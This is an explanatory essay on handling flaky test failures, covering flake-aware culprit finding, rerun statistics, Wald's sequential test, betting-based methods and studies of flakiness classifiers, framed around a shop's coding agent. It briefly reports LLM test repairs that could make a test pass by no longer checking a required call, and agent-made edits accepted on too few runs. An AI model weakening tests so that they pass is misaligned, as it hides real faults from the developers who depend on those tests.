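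The shop's agent can do something similar by testing a prediction that follows from its explanation. If slow date parsing makes checkout time out, adding a delay to the parser should make the test fail more often. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

### When many changes are suspects

Google doesn't run every test on every change, so when a test fails, any change since its last pass might be the *culprit*, the change that broke it. The usual way to find the culprit is *bisection*, which runs the test on the version in the middle of that range. If the test fails, the culprit is that change or an earlier one, and if it passes, the culprit is a later one. Each run halves the range, so searching a thousand changes takes about ten runs.

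A chance failure breaks bisection because it permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the suspect changes. Developers can repeat every run several times, but *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) reports that more repeats keep adding computation while accuracy levels off. Its algorithm, FACF, instead tracks the probability that each suspect is the culprit and the probability that there is no culprit because the original failure happened by chance.

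The starting probabilities can all be equal, but Google improves on this with two kinds of information. Changes to files closer to the test in the build graph get a higher probability, and the record of real and flaky breakages determines the probability that there is no culprit.

FACF assumes that a broken version always fails and that a sound version fails with probability *f*, the estimated flake rate. After each run, it updates the probabilities as follows:

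- If a version passes, that change and all earlier ones drop to zero. Later changes and "no culprit" are multiplied by 1 − *f*.
- If a version fails, that change and all earlier ones keep their weight. Later changes and "no culprit" are multiplied by *f*, because the failure must have been chance if one of those is true.

It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To choose the next run, FACF adds up the probabilities from the oldest change to the newest until the total reaches one half. It tests the version just before the change that brings the total to one half, because a pass there would clear everything earlier. If the earlier changes already have zero probability, it tests the change itself. If the total reaches one half only at "no culprit", it reruns the newest version, where the test originally failed.

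Suppose the shop merged four commits, A, B, C and D, in that order, and the checkout test then failed at D. Change C really did break checkout. The agent sets *f* at 10%, to be cautious, and gives "no culprit" a probability of 40%. B is closest to the checkout test, so it gets the largest share of the rest. The first run, at B, happens to fail by chance:

| Latest result | A | B | C | D | No culprit |
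|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| B fails | 22% | 65% | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| A passes | 0% | 83% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| B passes | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 67% |
| D fails | 0% | 0% | 63% | 21% | 17% |
| C fails | 0% | 0% | 94% | 3% | 3% |

Plain bisection would also have tested B and then A, and would have identified B as the culprit after two runs. Under FACF, B is also a suspect, but C still has a 3% probability of being the culprit, so FACF tests B again. B passes, which rules it out, and "no culprit" becomes the most likely explanation until D fails again. Three more failures at C would raise C's probability to 99.99%.

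Henderson and colleagues compared FACF with bisection on 13,600 test breakages at Google, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was a real culprit, the production version of FACF found it in about 97.5% of cases and plain bisection in about 96.1%, a small gain that still removes about a third of the errors. When there was no culprit, FACF was clearly more accurate and needed slightly fewer runs. The comparison may favour FACF somewhat, because the dataset came from a production system that used the same algorithm, and Google then verified that system's conclusions.

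The number of failing tests in the data was also a clue to whether a breakage was real. Ranges of changes with a real culprit averaged 224 failing tests, compared with 8 for ranges without one. Averages can hide a lot of variation, and a real fault may break only one test. But if a hundred tests start failing together, it is unlikely that each failed independently by chance.

FACF does set some probabilities to zero. Before the search begins, Google uses the build graph to remove every change that the test doesn't depend on. This is reasonable where developers must declare dependencies and most tests can't use the network. In a smaller company, where a test might read any file or call any service, it would be safer to give these changes a small probability.

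The assumption that broken versions always fail is riskier. If the fault in C appeared only half the time, one lucky pass would permanently rule out C, the real cause. For intermittent faults, V8's procedure first repeats the test at a bad version, doubling the number of repetitions or the time allowed until the test has failed enough times, for example four. It then moves back through the history in growing steps until it finds a version without failures, and bisects between that version and the oldest bad one. If a batch of runs produces four independent failures on average, a bad version will pass every run in a batch about 2% of the time. If the first four failures were partly luck and the true average is two, this rises to 14%. V8 recommends repeating the search with more runs when confidence in a suspect is low.

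Errors can be more common than expected when runs of a test aren't independent. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google configured FACF to be right 99.99% of the time but later measured 99.54%, so errors were about 46 times as common as intended. The paper points out that the time of day or the load on a machine can affect some tests, so several runs in a row may fail for the same reason.

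Even 99.54% was too low for reverting changes automatically, because it counts tests and not changes. A change that breaks 200 tests adds 200 correct verdicts, while a harmless change blamed for one flaky test adds a single wrong one. Only 77.37% of the blamed changes had actually caused a failure. Reverting every blamed change would have undone roughly 20 to 130 harmless changes a day, and each author would have had to investigate a test that their change had never affected. Core library developers faced the greatest risk, since so many tests depend on their code. Google's usual rule had been to revert a change automatically only if it was blamed for breaking at least ten tests.

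## Repeating a failed test

Rerunning a test takes little effort and no understanding of the code, so it is usually the first thing an agent does after a failure. The agent still has to decide how many times to rerun the test and what to conclude if some runs pass and others fail.

### How many failures in a row

If a test on sound code fails with probability *f*, and the runs are independent, then *k* reruns all fail with probability *f*ᵏ. An agent that accepts a probability *p* of being fooled by such a streak therefore needs

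*k* = log(*p*)/log(*f*), rounded up

With a flake rate of 20% and *p* at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 5.7, so the agent needs six failed reruns. The shop's checkout test, with a 2% flake rate, needs three, and a test that fails half the time on sound code needs fourteen.

Here *p* is the probability that sound code produces the streak, not the probability that a given streak is chance. Suppose a company checks 10,000 chance failures a day, all on tests with a 20% flake rate. Even if it reran each test six times, one would fail all six reruns about every day and a half, raising a false alarm. If the company also had only one real breakage a week, most of the six-failure streaks would be false alarms.

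A flaky test that fails will usually pass within five reruns. In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of open-source Java projects 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests. For 87.8% of them, the longest streak of failures was five or fewer. They therefore recommend up to five reruns after a failure, half of Google's default of ten. Most of the remaining tests needed far more than ten reruns, so raising the limit from five to ten would identify few additional flaky tests.

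Stopping after one rerun is riskier. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 35,634 builds whose outcome changed when someone reran them. Of these, 29% changed only after more than one rerun, and the maximum was 20. A build runs many tests, though, so a second failure may come from a different test than the first.

### What a pass proves

These studies measure how soon an unstable test passes, but a pass doesn't always mean the edit is harmless. A pass rules out a fault that causes a failure in every run, but it only roughly halves the odds of a fault that causes one in half of runs, and it is almost no evidence against a fault that causes one in 1% of runs.

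If a test's true failure rate is *r*, the probability that it passes *n* times in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 clean runs of the checkout test, up to 3% of checkouts could still be failing, which would be 30 orders a day for a shop with 1,000 daily orders.

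The book *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates how many clean runs it takes to be 99% confident that a known fault is gone. An agent needs 44 clean runs if the fault used to appear in 10% of runs, and nearly 460 if it appeared in 1%.

Many flaky tests fail even less often than that. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* ran the tests of a quantum-computing library 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. Of the 62 flaky tests it found, 34 failed in at most one run in 1,000. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, 50 reruns have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one failure, and 1,000 reruns have a 63% chance. The paper suggests a few reruns for each change, more overnight, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

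Instead of running the test more times, the agent can make the failure more common. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* calculates that if a specially written test raises the failure rate from 1% to 30%, the number of clean runs needed drops from 458 to 13. The agent can add a delay where it suspects a race between threads, as Rafi and colleagues did with their two-second pause, or put the system under a heavier load. It can also count near misses. One bug in the Linux kernel appeared about once in a hundred hours of testing, but a related near miss happened about once an hour. Developers found the cause in less than a week by counting near misses, and the book estimates that it would otherwise have taken months.

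Running the test on a weaker machine can also make an intermittent failure more frequent. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (Silva, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that failed in 2 of 300 runs on a machine with four processor cores, and in 80 of 300 when limited to a tenth of one core. But a weak machine can also cause failures that customers would never see, so the agent should do its baseline runs on an equally weak machine.

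### Checking that a fix worked

Uber's FlakyGuard system uses a language model to repair flaky tests (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025, *FlakyGuard*). It first tries to reproduce the failure by running the test 1,000 times by default. If no run fails, it runs the whole group of tests another 1,000 times, in case the failure depends on another test. Over six months it reproduced 71.6% of 1,115 flaky tests. The rest must fail very rarely or only under conditions that the reruns did not recreate.

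A proposed fix then has to pass the same number of runs without failing. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs mean the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That is strong evidence that the fix worked if the test used to fail in one run in ten, but if it used to fail in one run in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 runs would pass even if the fix did nothing.

Clean runs also don't show whether a test was repaired or weakened. In one of Uber's tests, a background task sometimes hadn't called a function by the time the test ended. One easy fix was to stop requiring the call, but the test would then pass every time, even when a bug prevented the call. Developers told Li and colleagues that they didn't want such fixes.

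Meissner's *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt* describes a similar experience in 2026 at the software consultancy thoughtbot, where a group of flaky tests was causing 60% of CI runs to fail. Over the years, several developers had each spent a week on the problem without success. The coding agent Claude Code worked on it overnight, running the group repeatedly and analysing the failures. Batches of five runs were enough at first, because the errors occurred about 20% of the time. As Claude fixed the common errors, the remaining ones were rarer, and Meissner had to tell it to use batches of ten, then fifty, then a hundred. Eventually it found no errors.

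Five runs will often reveal such an error but are too few to confirm a fix. If a test fails 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance of at least one failure in five runs, but also a 33% chance that all five pass with nothing fixed. An agent that sees five passes after a useless edit can easily conclude that the edit worked. Claude's changes contained many useless edits, typically several per test alongside one crucial line. Meissner needed two weeks to make the changes usable, partly because he had Claude do hundreds more runs to separate coincidences from real improvements. The tests then went back into CI and caused no failures on the main version of the code.

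*Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude* describes how the programmer Warne at first committed Claude's proposed fixes without really understanding them. A colleague later questioned many of them, and several that had sounded plausible turned out to have no effect. Because the failures were random, it was hard to tell whether any one change had worked.

### Comparing two failure rates

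Sometimes the agent already knows that a test is flaky and wants to know whether an edit made it worse. It then has to compare two failure rates, which takes many more runs than confirming a single failure. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, uses a standard formula for the number of runs on each version:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

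Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two failure rates, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how often the agent is willing to raise a false alarm or miss a real difference. The usual choices are a 5% false alarm rate, counting apparent changes in either direction, and a 20% miss rate. These make *z*₁ 1.96 and *z*₂ 0.84. To tell a 1% failure rate from 5%, the agent needs

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) / 0.04² ≈ 280

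runs on each version. If it cares only about increases, *z*₁ drops to 1.645 and about 220 runs are enough. The number is large because failures are rare at both rates. In 280 runs, the agent would expect about 3 failures at 1% and 14 at 5%.

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the failure rates, so small differences take many more runs to detect. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 runs on each version. If the checkout test used to fail once in fifty runs and now fails once in five, about 44 runs on each version are enough to detect the change.

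### Wald's sequential test

These formulas set the number of runs in advance, which wastes runs if the first few results are already decisive. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding after each result whether to continue. To use it, the agent needs two specific hypotheses. After each run, it updates the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

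For the checkout test, let the hypotheses be a fault that shows in 50% of runs and mere noise with a 2% flake rate. A failure is 25 times as likely under the fault (0.5/0.02), so it multiplies the ratio by 25. A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.51 (0.5/0.98). If α is the false alarm rate the agent will accept and β the miss rate, Wald's rule is:

- Conclude that there is a fault once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α.
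- Conclude that it was noise once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, run the test again.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.053. The ratio starts at 1, and the rule then gives:

| Results of fresh reruns | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 25 | Fault |
| Pass | 0.51 | Run again |
| Pass, failure | 12.8 | Run again |
| Pass, failure, failure | 319 | Fault |
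| Four passes | 0.068 | Run again |
| Five passes | 0.035 | Noise |

The agent therefore concludes that there is a fault after one failed rerun, or that the failure was noise after five straight passes. The actual error rates, about 2.5% for false alarms and just over 3% for misses, are somewhat lower than the agent's targets because either outcome takes the ratio past a boundary instead of exactly to it.

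The agent should leave the failure that prompted the reruns out of the ratio. Including it would multiply the ratio by 25 and take it past the upper boundary before the first rerun, so the agent would declare a fault every time a sound test failed by chance. The false alarm rate would be 100% instead of 5%, because Wald's calculation assumes that a sound test usually passes its first run, but the agent applies the procedure only to tests that have just failed. The first failure belongs in the starting probability of a half-the-time fault, which it raised from 1% to 20%.

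The shop's 1% bar also required five passes, but the two counts needn't agree, because Wald's boundaries don't depend on base rates or costs. A shop where a missed regression would do more harm could choose a lower miss rate, such as 1%, which would require seven straight passes before the agent dismissed the failure.

The choice of hypotheses matters more. A fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. To distinguish such a fault from a 2% flake rate with the same 5% error rates, the agent needs 35 straight passes. It should set the first hypothesis at the lowest failure rate that would matter to the shop and accept that rarer faults may go undetected.

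This method needs the fewest runs on average of any method with the same error rates, provided one of the two hypotheses is true. According to the formulas in *AgentAssay*, it takes about 54 runs on average to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, whichever pass rate is true. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100.

An agent may run out of time before it reaches either boundary. *AgentAssay* has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that don't settle the question. If a system has to pass at least 85% of the time, 45 passes in 50 runs (90%) are inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be 79%. The same pass rate over 200 runs is enough to confirm that the system meets the requirement.

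### Looking after every run

An agent that applies an ordinary statistical test after every rerun will raise too many false alarms. A 5% false alarm rate holds only if the agent fixes the number of runs in advance and checks the results once, because each extra check is another chance for noise to look like a regression. In a simulation of competing forecasts, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) found that the false alarm rate of common tests, nominally 5%, could reach 15% when the analyst was free to stop early.

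Wald's test lets an agent check the results after every run, but only if the agent follows the stopping rule it chose at the start. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) contrasts this with *anytime-valid* methods, which let an agent stop at any moment, even for a reason it hadn't foreseen. For example, a user might interrupt the reruns in the evening and ask the agent to continue the next day.

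*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such methods as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Suppose the agent starts with $1 and bets on every rerun of the checkout test. A failure multiplies its money by 25 and a pass by 0.51, just like the likelihood ratio. If the flake rate really is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 0.51 ≈ 1

so the game is fair, and on average the agent neither gains nor loses. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for this purpose, then limits the probability that the agent's money ever reaches $20 to at most 1 in 20. "Ever" covers every possible look, so the agent can stop whenever it likes and declare a fault if it has $20 or more.

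Having little money left doesn't show that the code is sound. To show that, the agent needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the test now fails at least half the time. A pass multiplies the money by 1.96 and a failure multiplies it by 0.04. Five straight passes turn $1 into about $29, which is again enough to conclude that the code has no fault that makes the test fail that often.

Betting also helps when the agent doesn't know how often the fault would make the test fail. It can divide its dollar equally among bets on faults that cause failures in 100%, 50% and 10% of runs. The game is still fair if the code is sound. One failure multiplies these stakes by 50, 25 and 5, for a total of about $27. A pass wipes out the first stake but leaves most of the third, so the agent can still detect a rare fault later.

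This freedom lowers the test's power, so the agent may need more runs to detect the same fault than it would with a well-chosen fixed number. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* also reports this loss of power, although in its case study of real forecasts the two approaches led to essentially the same conclusions.

### When reruns are not independent

All of these methods fail if the agent uses the wrong flake rate for its reruns. If half of chance failures repeat on the next run, as in the earlier payment service example, a streak of *k* failed reruns has probability 0.5ᵏ instead of 0.02ᵏ, and getting below 1 in 10,000 takes fourteen reruns instead of three. If the service will be down for an hour, reruns within that hour won't help. Anytime-valid methods have the same weakness, because the bet is fair only if each new run has at most a 2% probability of failing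 by chance, whatever happened before.

Rerunning a failed test on the same machine can mislead an agent if that machine is short of resources. In the example from Silva and colleagues, the flake rate was 0.7% with full resources and 27% with limited resources. An agent that assumes 0.7% would treat two failed reruns as nearly conclusive evidence of a regression, since sound code would fail both less than once in 20,000 attempts. With limited resources, sound code would fail both about 7% of the time. In the study, 46.5% of the flaky tests failed at significantly different rates when the researchers limited the machine's resources. Moving at least one rerun to another machine guards against mistaking a resource shortage for a regression.

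Agents often rerun a failed test on its own because that is faster than running the whole suite, but this can change how often the test fails. Lam and colleagues describe a test that had 1.5 seconds to start a server and get a reply. It failed in 10.9% of runs in the suite but 39.1% of runs on its own, because earlier tests in the suite had often caused Java to speed up the code it needed. More commonly, tests failed less often on their own. Of the 107 tests that were flaky in the suite, 53 never failed in 4,000 runs on their own. A pass in isolation may therefore only show that the agent has removed the conditions for the failure.

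The server test also failed up to seven times in a row in the suite. Its highest failure rate in any test order was 20.1%. At that rate, seven independent failures in a row would occur about once in 75,000 attempts, so the runs were almost certainly not independent.

**Leftover state.** Rerunning a test can itself cause failures if earlier runs left something behind. In one of the projects that Lam and colleagues studied, three tests each marked a network port as used by creating a temporary file, which they never deleted. There were 152 ports, so all three tests passed in the first 50 runs of the suite, one failed in the 51st, and all three failed in every run after that. GitLab's *Unhealthy tests*, a guide for the company's developers, says that GitLab retries failing tests once in a separate process. This clears whatever the first attempt left in memory, but not necessarily what it left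 on disk or in a database.

Some build tools skip a test if none of its inputs have changed and print the cached result instead. An agent that asks for five reruns may see the same cached pass five times. It should turn off the cache and check that the test took a normal amount of time to run.

**Time of day.** GitLab lists tests that fail only at certain times or dates as a separate category. For example, if one part of a test uses New York time and another uses universal time, their dates differ every evening. Ten reruns at 9 p.m. will all fail, even though the test will pass every time the next morning. The agent can set the test's clock to the time of the original failure, or spread its reruns over a day.

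*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends starting every run from the same state, so that earlier runs can't influence later ones. This makes the runs closer to independent, but if the saved state is faulty, for example because it contains an expired card, every run will fail for that reason. A baseline run from the same state would expose the problem.

Failures of different tests aren't independent either. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 runs of each of 24 Java test suites and found that 75% of the flaky tests tended to fail in clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests. The main causes were network trouble and unstable outside services. If thirteen of the shop's tests fail at once, one brief network fault may have caused them all, and multiplying their flake rates together would greatly understate the probability that the failures are noise.

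### Rerunning until green

A common policy is to rerun a failed test until it passes and then carry on. The *flaky test handler* add-on for Jenkins, a widely used CI tool, supports a version of this. It reruns a failed test up to a chosen number of times. If the test passes, the add-on stops rerunning it and marks it as a "Flake". The build then counts as successful if no other test failed.

This policy works well if every real fault makes the test fail every time. With any other fault, enough reruns will almost certainly produce a pass. If a fault makes the test fail with probability *s*, the probability that *k* reruns all fail is *s*ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. A checkout that fails half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five reruns. Even a checkout that fails 90% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten.

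Allowing more reruns therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real regressions. GitLab defines a flaky test as one that sometimes fails but eventually passes "if you retry it enough times", and a sound test of a checkout that works only intermittently also fits that definition.

The policy also discards most of what the agent has learned. Suppose the checkout test fails, fails twice more on reruns, and then passes. Under the policy, the agent treats this as a flake and can go ahead with the edit. Under Wald's method, the two failed reruns and the pass give a likelihood ratio of 319 in favour of a fault that makes the test fail half the time, which raises the probability of such a fault from 20% to about 99%.

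## How the label "flaky" hides real faults

Rerunning a failed test until it passes discards the evidence from that failure. Once a test has failed and then passed a few times, many teams also label it flaky and discount its later failures. Teams do need some way to handle unreliable tests, because a single one can block everyone's work. According to the Google Testing Blog, all of a project's tests at Google had to pass before developers could submit code or release the project.

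Besides retrying failed tests automatically, some teams keep a list of known flaky tests and ignore their failures. Others *quarantine* these tests, so a failure no longer blocks a change, or stop running them. In Mozilla's bug tracker, jmaher proposed disabling tests that fail in about 10% of runs and monitoring those that fail in about 5%.

A *classifier* instead predicts flakiness from a test's code or past results, which could save the computing time spent on reruns. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 500 hours of computing a day for handling flaky failures in one part of SAP HANA's testing.

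### What GitHub gained

In 2020, the code-hosting company GitHub built a system that combined retries with a record of each test's failures. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* reports that 1 in 11 commits to its main codebase used to have a build fail because of a flaky test. With the new system, this fell to 1 in 200.

GitHub's earlier checks, which included a plain retry, had identified only 25% of flaky failures. The new system reruns a failed test three times, each time under different conditions:

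- In the same process. A pass suggests randomness or a race between threads.
- In the same process with the clock moved forward. A pass suggests a wrong assumption about time.
- On a different machine. A pass here alone suggests test order or leftover state.

Together these retries identify 90% of flaky failures. The system also scores each flaky test by how often it fails and how many branches, developers and deployments it affects. If the score is high enough, the system opens an issue and assigns it to the people who last changed the test or the related code. This lets developers concentrate on the few worst cases. Only 0.4% of GitHub's flaky tests had failed 100 times or more.

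The 18-fold improvement is a drop in failed builds, and the system lets a build succeed when a retry passes. The figure therefore measures the drop in interruptions, and GitHub doesn't report how many real faults the retries let through. Suppose the shop's new date parser rejects 29 February. On that day the checkout test fails, then passes when retried with the clock moved forward, so the system would label the failure flaky. But the wrong assumption about time is in the product, so customers can't check out until March.

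### Precise and mostly wrong about faults

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) measured how many real failures a flakiness classifier would hide. The researchers collected 10,000 consecutive builds of the web browser Chromium, covering nine months of 2022 and about 200,000 tests. Chromium's CI reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, it labels the test flaky for that build and doesn't block the build. If all five fail, the build fails, and the researchers counted the failure as "fault-triggering".

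The researchers trained a classifier on the first 8,000 builds to recognise flaky tests by the words in their source code. For example, Chromium's web tests often contain words about waiting, which can hint at flakiness. The researchers then applied the classifier to every failure in the last 2,000 builds. Keeping the builds in order mattered because shuffling them would have greatly overstated the classifier's performance.

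| Result of Chromium's reruns | Classifier said real | Classifier said flaky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failed (fault-triggering) | 552 | 1,768 | 2,320 |
| At least one passed (flaky) | 2,435 | 215,068 | 217,503 |
| Total | 2,987 | 216,836 | 219,823 |

Of the 216,836 failures that the classifier labeled flaky, 215,068 were flaky, a precision of 99.2%. But it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 fault-triggering failures flaky, so it missed 76.2% of them. These misses barely affect the precision because there were 94 flaky failures for every fault-triggering one. Labeling every failure flaky would have given a precision of 98.9% and missed every fault. The classifier was also unreliable when it labeled failures fault-triggering, since only 552 of those 2,987 labels were correct, or about 18%.

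A "flaky" label from such a classifier should barely change an agent's estimate of how likely a failure is to reflect a real fault. In the Chromium data, 1.06% of all failures were fault-triggering, compared with 0.82% of those the classifier labeled flaky. The label is weak evidence because the classifier gave it to 76% of fault-triggering failures and 99% of flaky ones. If those rates held for the shop's tests, a "flaky" label after the first checkout failure would lower the probability of a real fault from 34% to 28%, still far above the shop's 1% threshold.

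Haben and colleagues report that about 76% of regression faults are missed, but the table counts test failures. One fault can cause several failures, and a team may need only one of them to be labeled correctly to notice the fault, so the share of faults missed could be lower.

### Flaky tests that find faults

Better detection of flaky tests would have fixed only part of the problem. Of the 1,768 missed failures, 1,305 came from tests with no record of flakiness in the training builds. The other 463, or 20% of all fault-triggering failures, came from tests that had flaked before. Even a perfect detector of flaky tests would have missed these 463, because the tests were flaky but these particular failures came from real faults.

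Across the whole dataset, 2,415 builds contained fault-triggering failures. In 1,766 of them (73%), every test that revealed a fault had flaked in some other build. A team that ignored every test on a complete list of flaky tests would have missed the faults in those builds. A list made at the time of each build would have hidden somewhat fewer faults if some of the tests first flaked later.

An agent should therefore judge the current failure, not the test's reputation. The test's history is still useful for estimating its flake rate. In Chromium, 87.9% of flaky tests had flaked at least once in the previous 35 builds, but so had 45.3% of fault-revealing tests. Because past flaking was only about twice as common among the flaky tests, it justifies somewhat more doubt about a failure but not dismissing it.

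Past results can be useful for ranking tests, which doesn't require a verdict on each failure. Haben and colleagues cite a system at Apple that ranked tests by how often and how unpredictably their results changed. Apple used the ranking to monitor tests and find the worst ones. It helped reduce flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of fault detection.

In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) compared Firefox builds by the number of crash reports from users. Builds whose tests all passed had a median of 2 reports. Those with flaky tests had a median of 514 for beta versions and 234 for production versions, close to the 508 and 291 for builds with any failing test. This is only a correlation, and a build that reaches more users might both undergo more testing and collect more crash reports. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that flaky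 failures are safe to ignore.

### Classifying failures

Haben and colleagues next trained classifiers on individual failures, so that the same test could count as flaky in one build and fault-revealing in another. One version still used only the words in the test. Another also used how long the run took and how often the test had recently flaked. Applying the published rates to the same 2,000 builds gives these approximate numbers of mistakes:

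| Classifier | Faults called flaky (misses) | Flaky failures called real (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests | 1,768 (76.2%) | 2,435 |
| Trained on failures, words only | 470 (20.3%) | 18,900 |
| Trained on failures, with duration and flake rate | 980 (42.3%) | 2,800 |

The last version had 45% fewer misses than the original and only slightly more false alarms. It also scored highest on the researchers' preferred measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the words-only version and 0.20 for the original.

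That score doesn't account for costs. Compared with the last version, the words-only version catches about 510 more fault-triggering failures and raises about 16,100 more false alarms, or 32 for each extra catch. If a diagnosis cost $20 and a missed failure $2,000, as in the shop, those 32 diagnoses would cost about $640, so the words-only version would be the better choice. But it would raise nine or ten false alarms in every build, and people would probably soon stop checking them. Haben and colleagues judged none of their classifiers good enough to use in Chromium's CI.

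### Doubts about the reruns

All these figures depend on Chromium's reruns to determine which failures were real. If a change introduces a fault that appears half the time, at least one of the five reruns will almost certainly pass, and the CI will label the failure flaky. The study would then count a classifier as correct if it also labeled the failure flaky. The study therefore measures how well classifiers detect persistent faults but provides almost no evidence about intermittent ones, so the true share of missed faults could be even higher.

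Reruns can also make noise look like a fault, for example when a service stays down through all five. The dataset contains 1.83 million flaky failures and only 17,171 fault-triggering ones. If there had been one additional chance failure that failed every rerun for every 200 flaky failures, about 9,200 of those 17,171 would be noise, which is more than half. Tests that have flaked before would be the most likely source, so the study may overstate how often flaky tests find faults.

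Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021) made the opposite choice in an earlier study of Chromium, *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*. They removed persistent failures of recently flaky tests from the data because they suspected these failures were noise. Their classifier then found 93.7% of the remaining real failures on Linux, and 98% of the failures it classified as real were real.

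The removed failures made up only 0.13% of a dataset of about 1.2 million, but there were roughly 1,500 of them, and only 1,769 real failures remained after all the cleaning. The removed cases were probably the ones a classifier would find hardest. The researchers also split the data at random instead of by date, which the 2023 study found makes such classifiers look better than they are.

Reruns alone can't show which choice was right, but the 2023 study's main finding holds either way. Even if all 463 missed failures from tests with a flaky past were noise, the original classifier would still have missed 1,305 of the remaining 1,857 failures, or 70%.

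### Recognising a failure by its error

Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by introducing the faults themselves. In *230,439 Test Failures Later*, Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024) made small changes to 22 Java projects and recorded which flaky tests failed as a result. They kept only failures that recurred in all 20 confirmation runs, then compared these 149,909 failures with a known cause to 80,530 flaky failures of the same 498 tests. Like the Chromium data, this dataset leaves out intermittent faults.

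Only 763 of the 80,530 flaky failures were distinct when compared by just their error type and stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the error occurred. This suggests labeling a failure flaky if it matches an earlier flaky failure of the same test and no earlier real one.

How well this works depends on the project. In Apache Ambari, the rule recognised 98% of flaky failures, and only 5 of 11,045 real failures matched a flaky one. In Apache HttpCore, it recognised none of the 354 flaky failures, and 26% of the real ones matched a flaky failure. The type of error explains much of the difference. The rule recognised nearly all flaky failures in which a machine's network name could not be found, and no real failures matched them. It recognised only about a fifth of those reported as an `AssertionError`, which often gives little information beyond the fact that a result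 was wrong.

A method that gave more weight to rare words in the error output did better, mislabelling only about 1% of real failures as flaky. But it also used line numbers, which shift when developers edit a file. Alshammari and colleagues took all their failures from a single version of each project, so the method may do worse on code that keeps changing.

An agent can still compare errors in this way, but a match on a vague message such as "expected true, got false" is weak evidence that two failures share a cause, and the agent should log more detail before relying on it. If a test fails with an error the agent has never seen from it, the test's flaky reputation is weak evidence that the new failure is noise.

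### What test code leaves out

Language models did poorly at identifying flaky tests from test code alone. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b whether each test was flaky. The best Matthews score was 0.27 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other. In some setups, up to 25% of the answers changed when the researchers repeated the same question.

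Newer, more capable models would still lack the same information. Two human reviewers looked at 50 of the flaky tests and often thought that a skilled developer would not recognise the problem from the code. They found some causes easy to see, such as a test that expects the entries of an unordered collection in a fixed order. But in another case, the test called a function that changed a shared counter, and nothing in the test showed this.

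Models trained to detect flaky tests can look much better than they are. Gültekin and colleagues trained one on Java tests and found that it detected 64% of flaky tests when the training data included other tests from the same projects, but 2% on projects it hadn't seen. It recognised nearly all flaky tests in a different collection, even on unseen projects, but most of those tests were flaky in ways that are visible in the code.

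They also examined 86 browser tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. Using the test code and the CI log, they could identify a cause for 42%. One researcher assigned the causes and chose "unknown" when in doubt, so others might identify more. In one case, the test failed because a live website was unavailable, which they could not have learned from reading the test.

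Whether a test is flaky may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) notes that most of SAP HANA's system tests show some flakiness if they run often enough, so it measures a flakiness rate instead. Gültekin and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a test fails in a given environment. Other classifiers, such as *NeuroFlake* (2026), sort flaky tests by cause, which may help with repairs but doesn't show whether a particular failure is real.

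### A safe quarantine

Quarantine can still be the right choice, because a very flaky test takes more effort to investigate than it saves. Before quarantining a test, the agent should check that it has also failed on code without the suspect edit, preferably on several unrelated branches. Otherwise the quarantine may hide a regression the test has just found.

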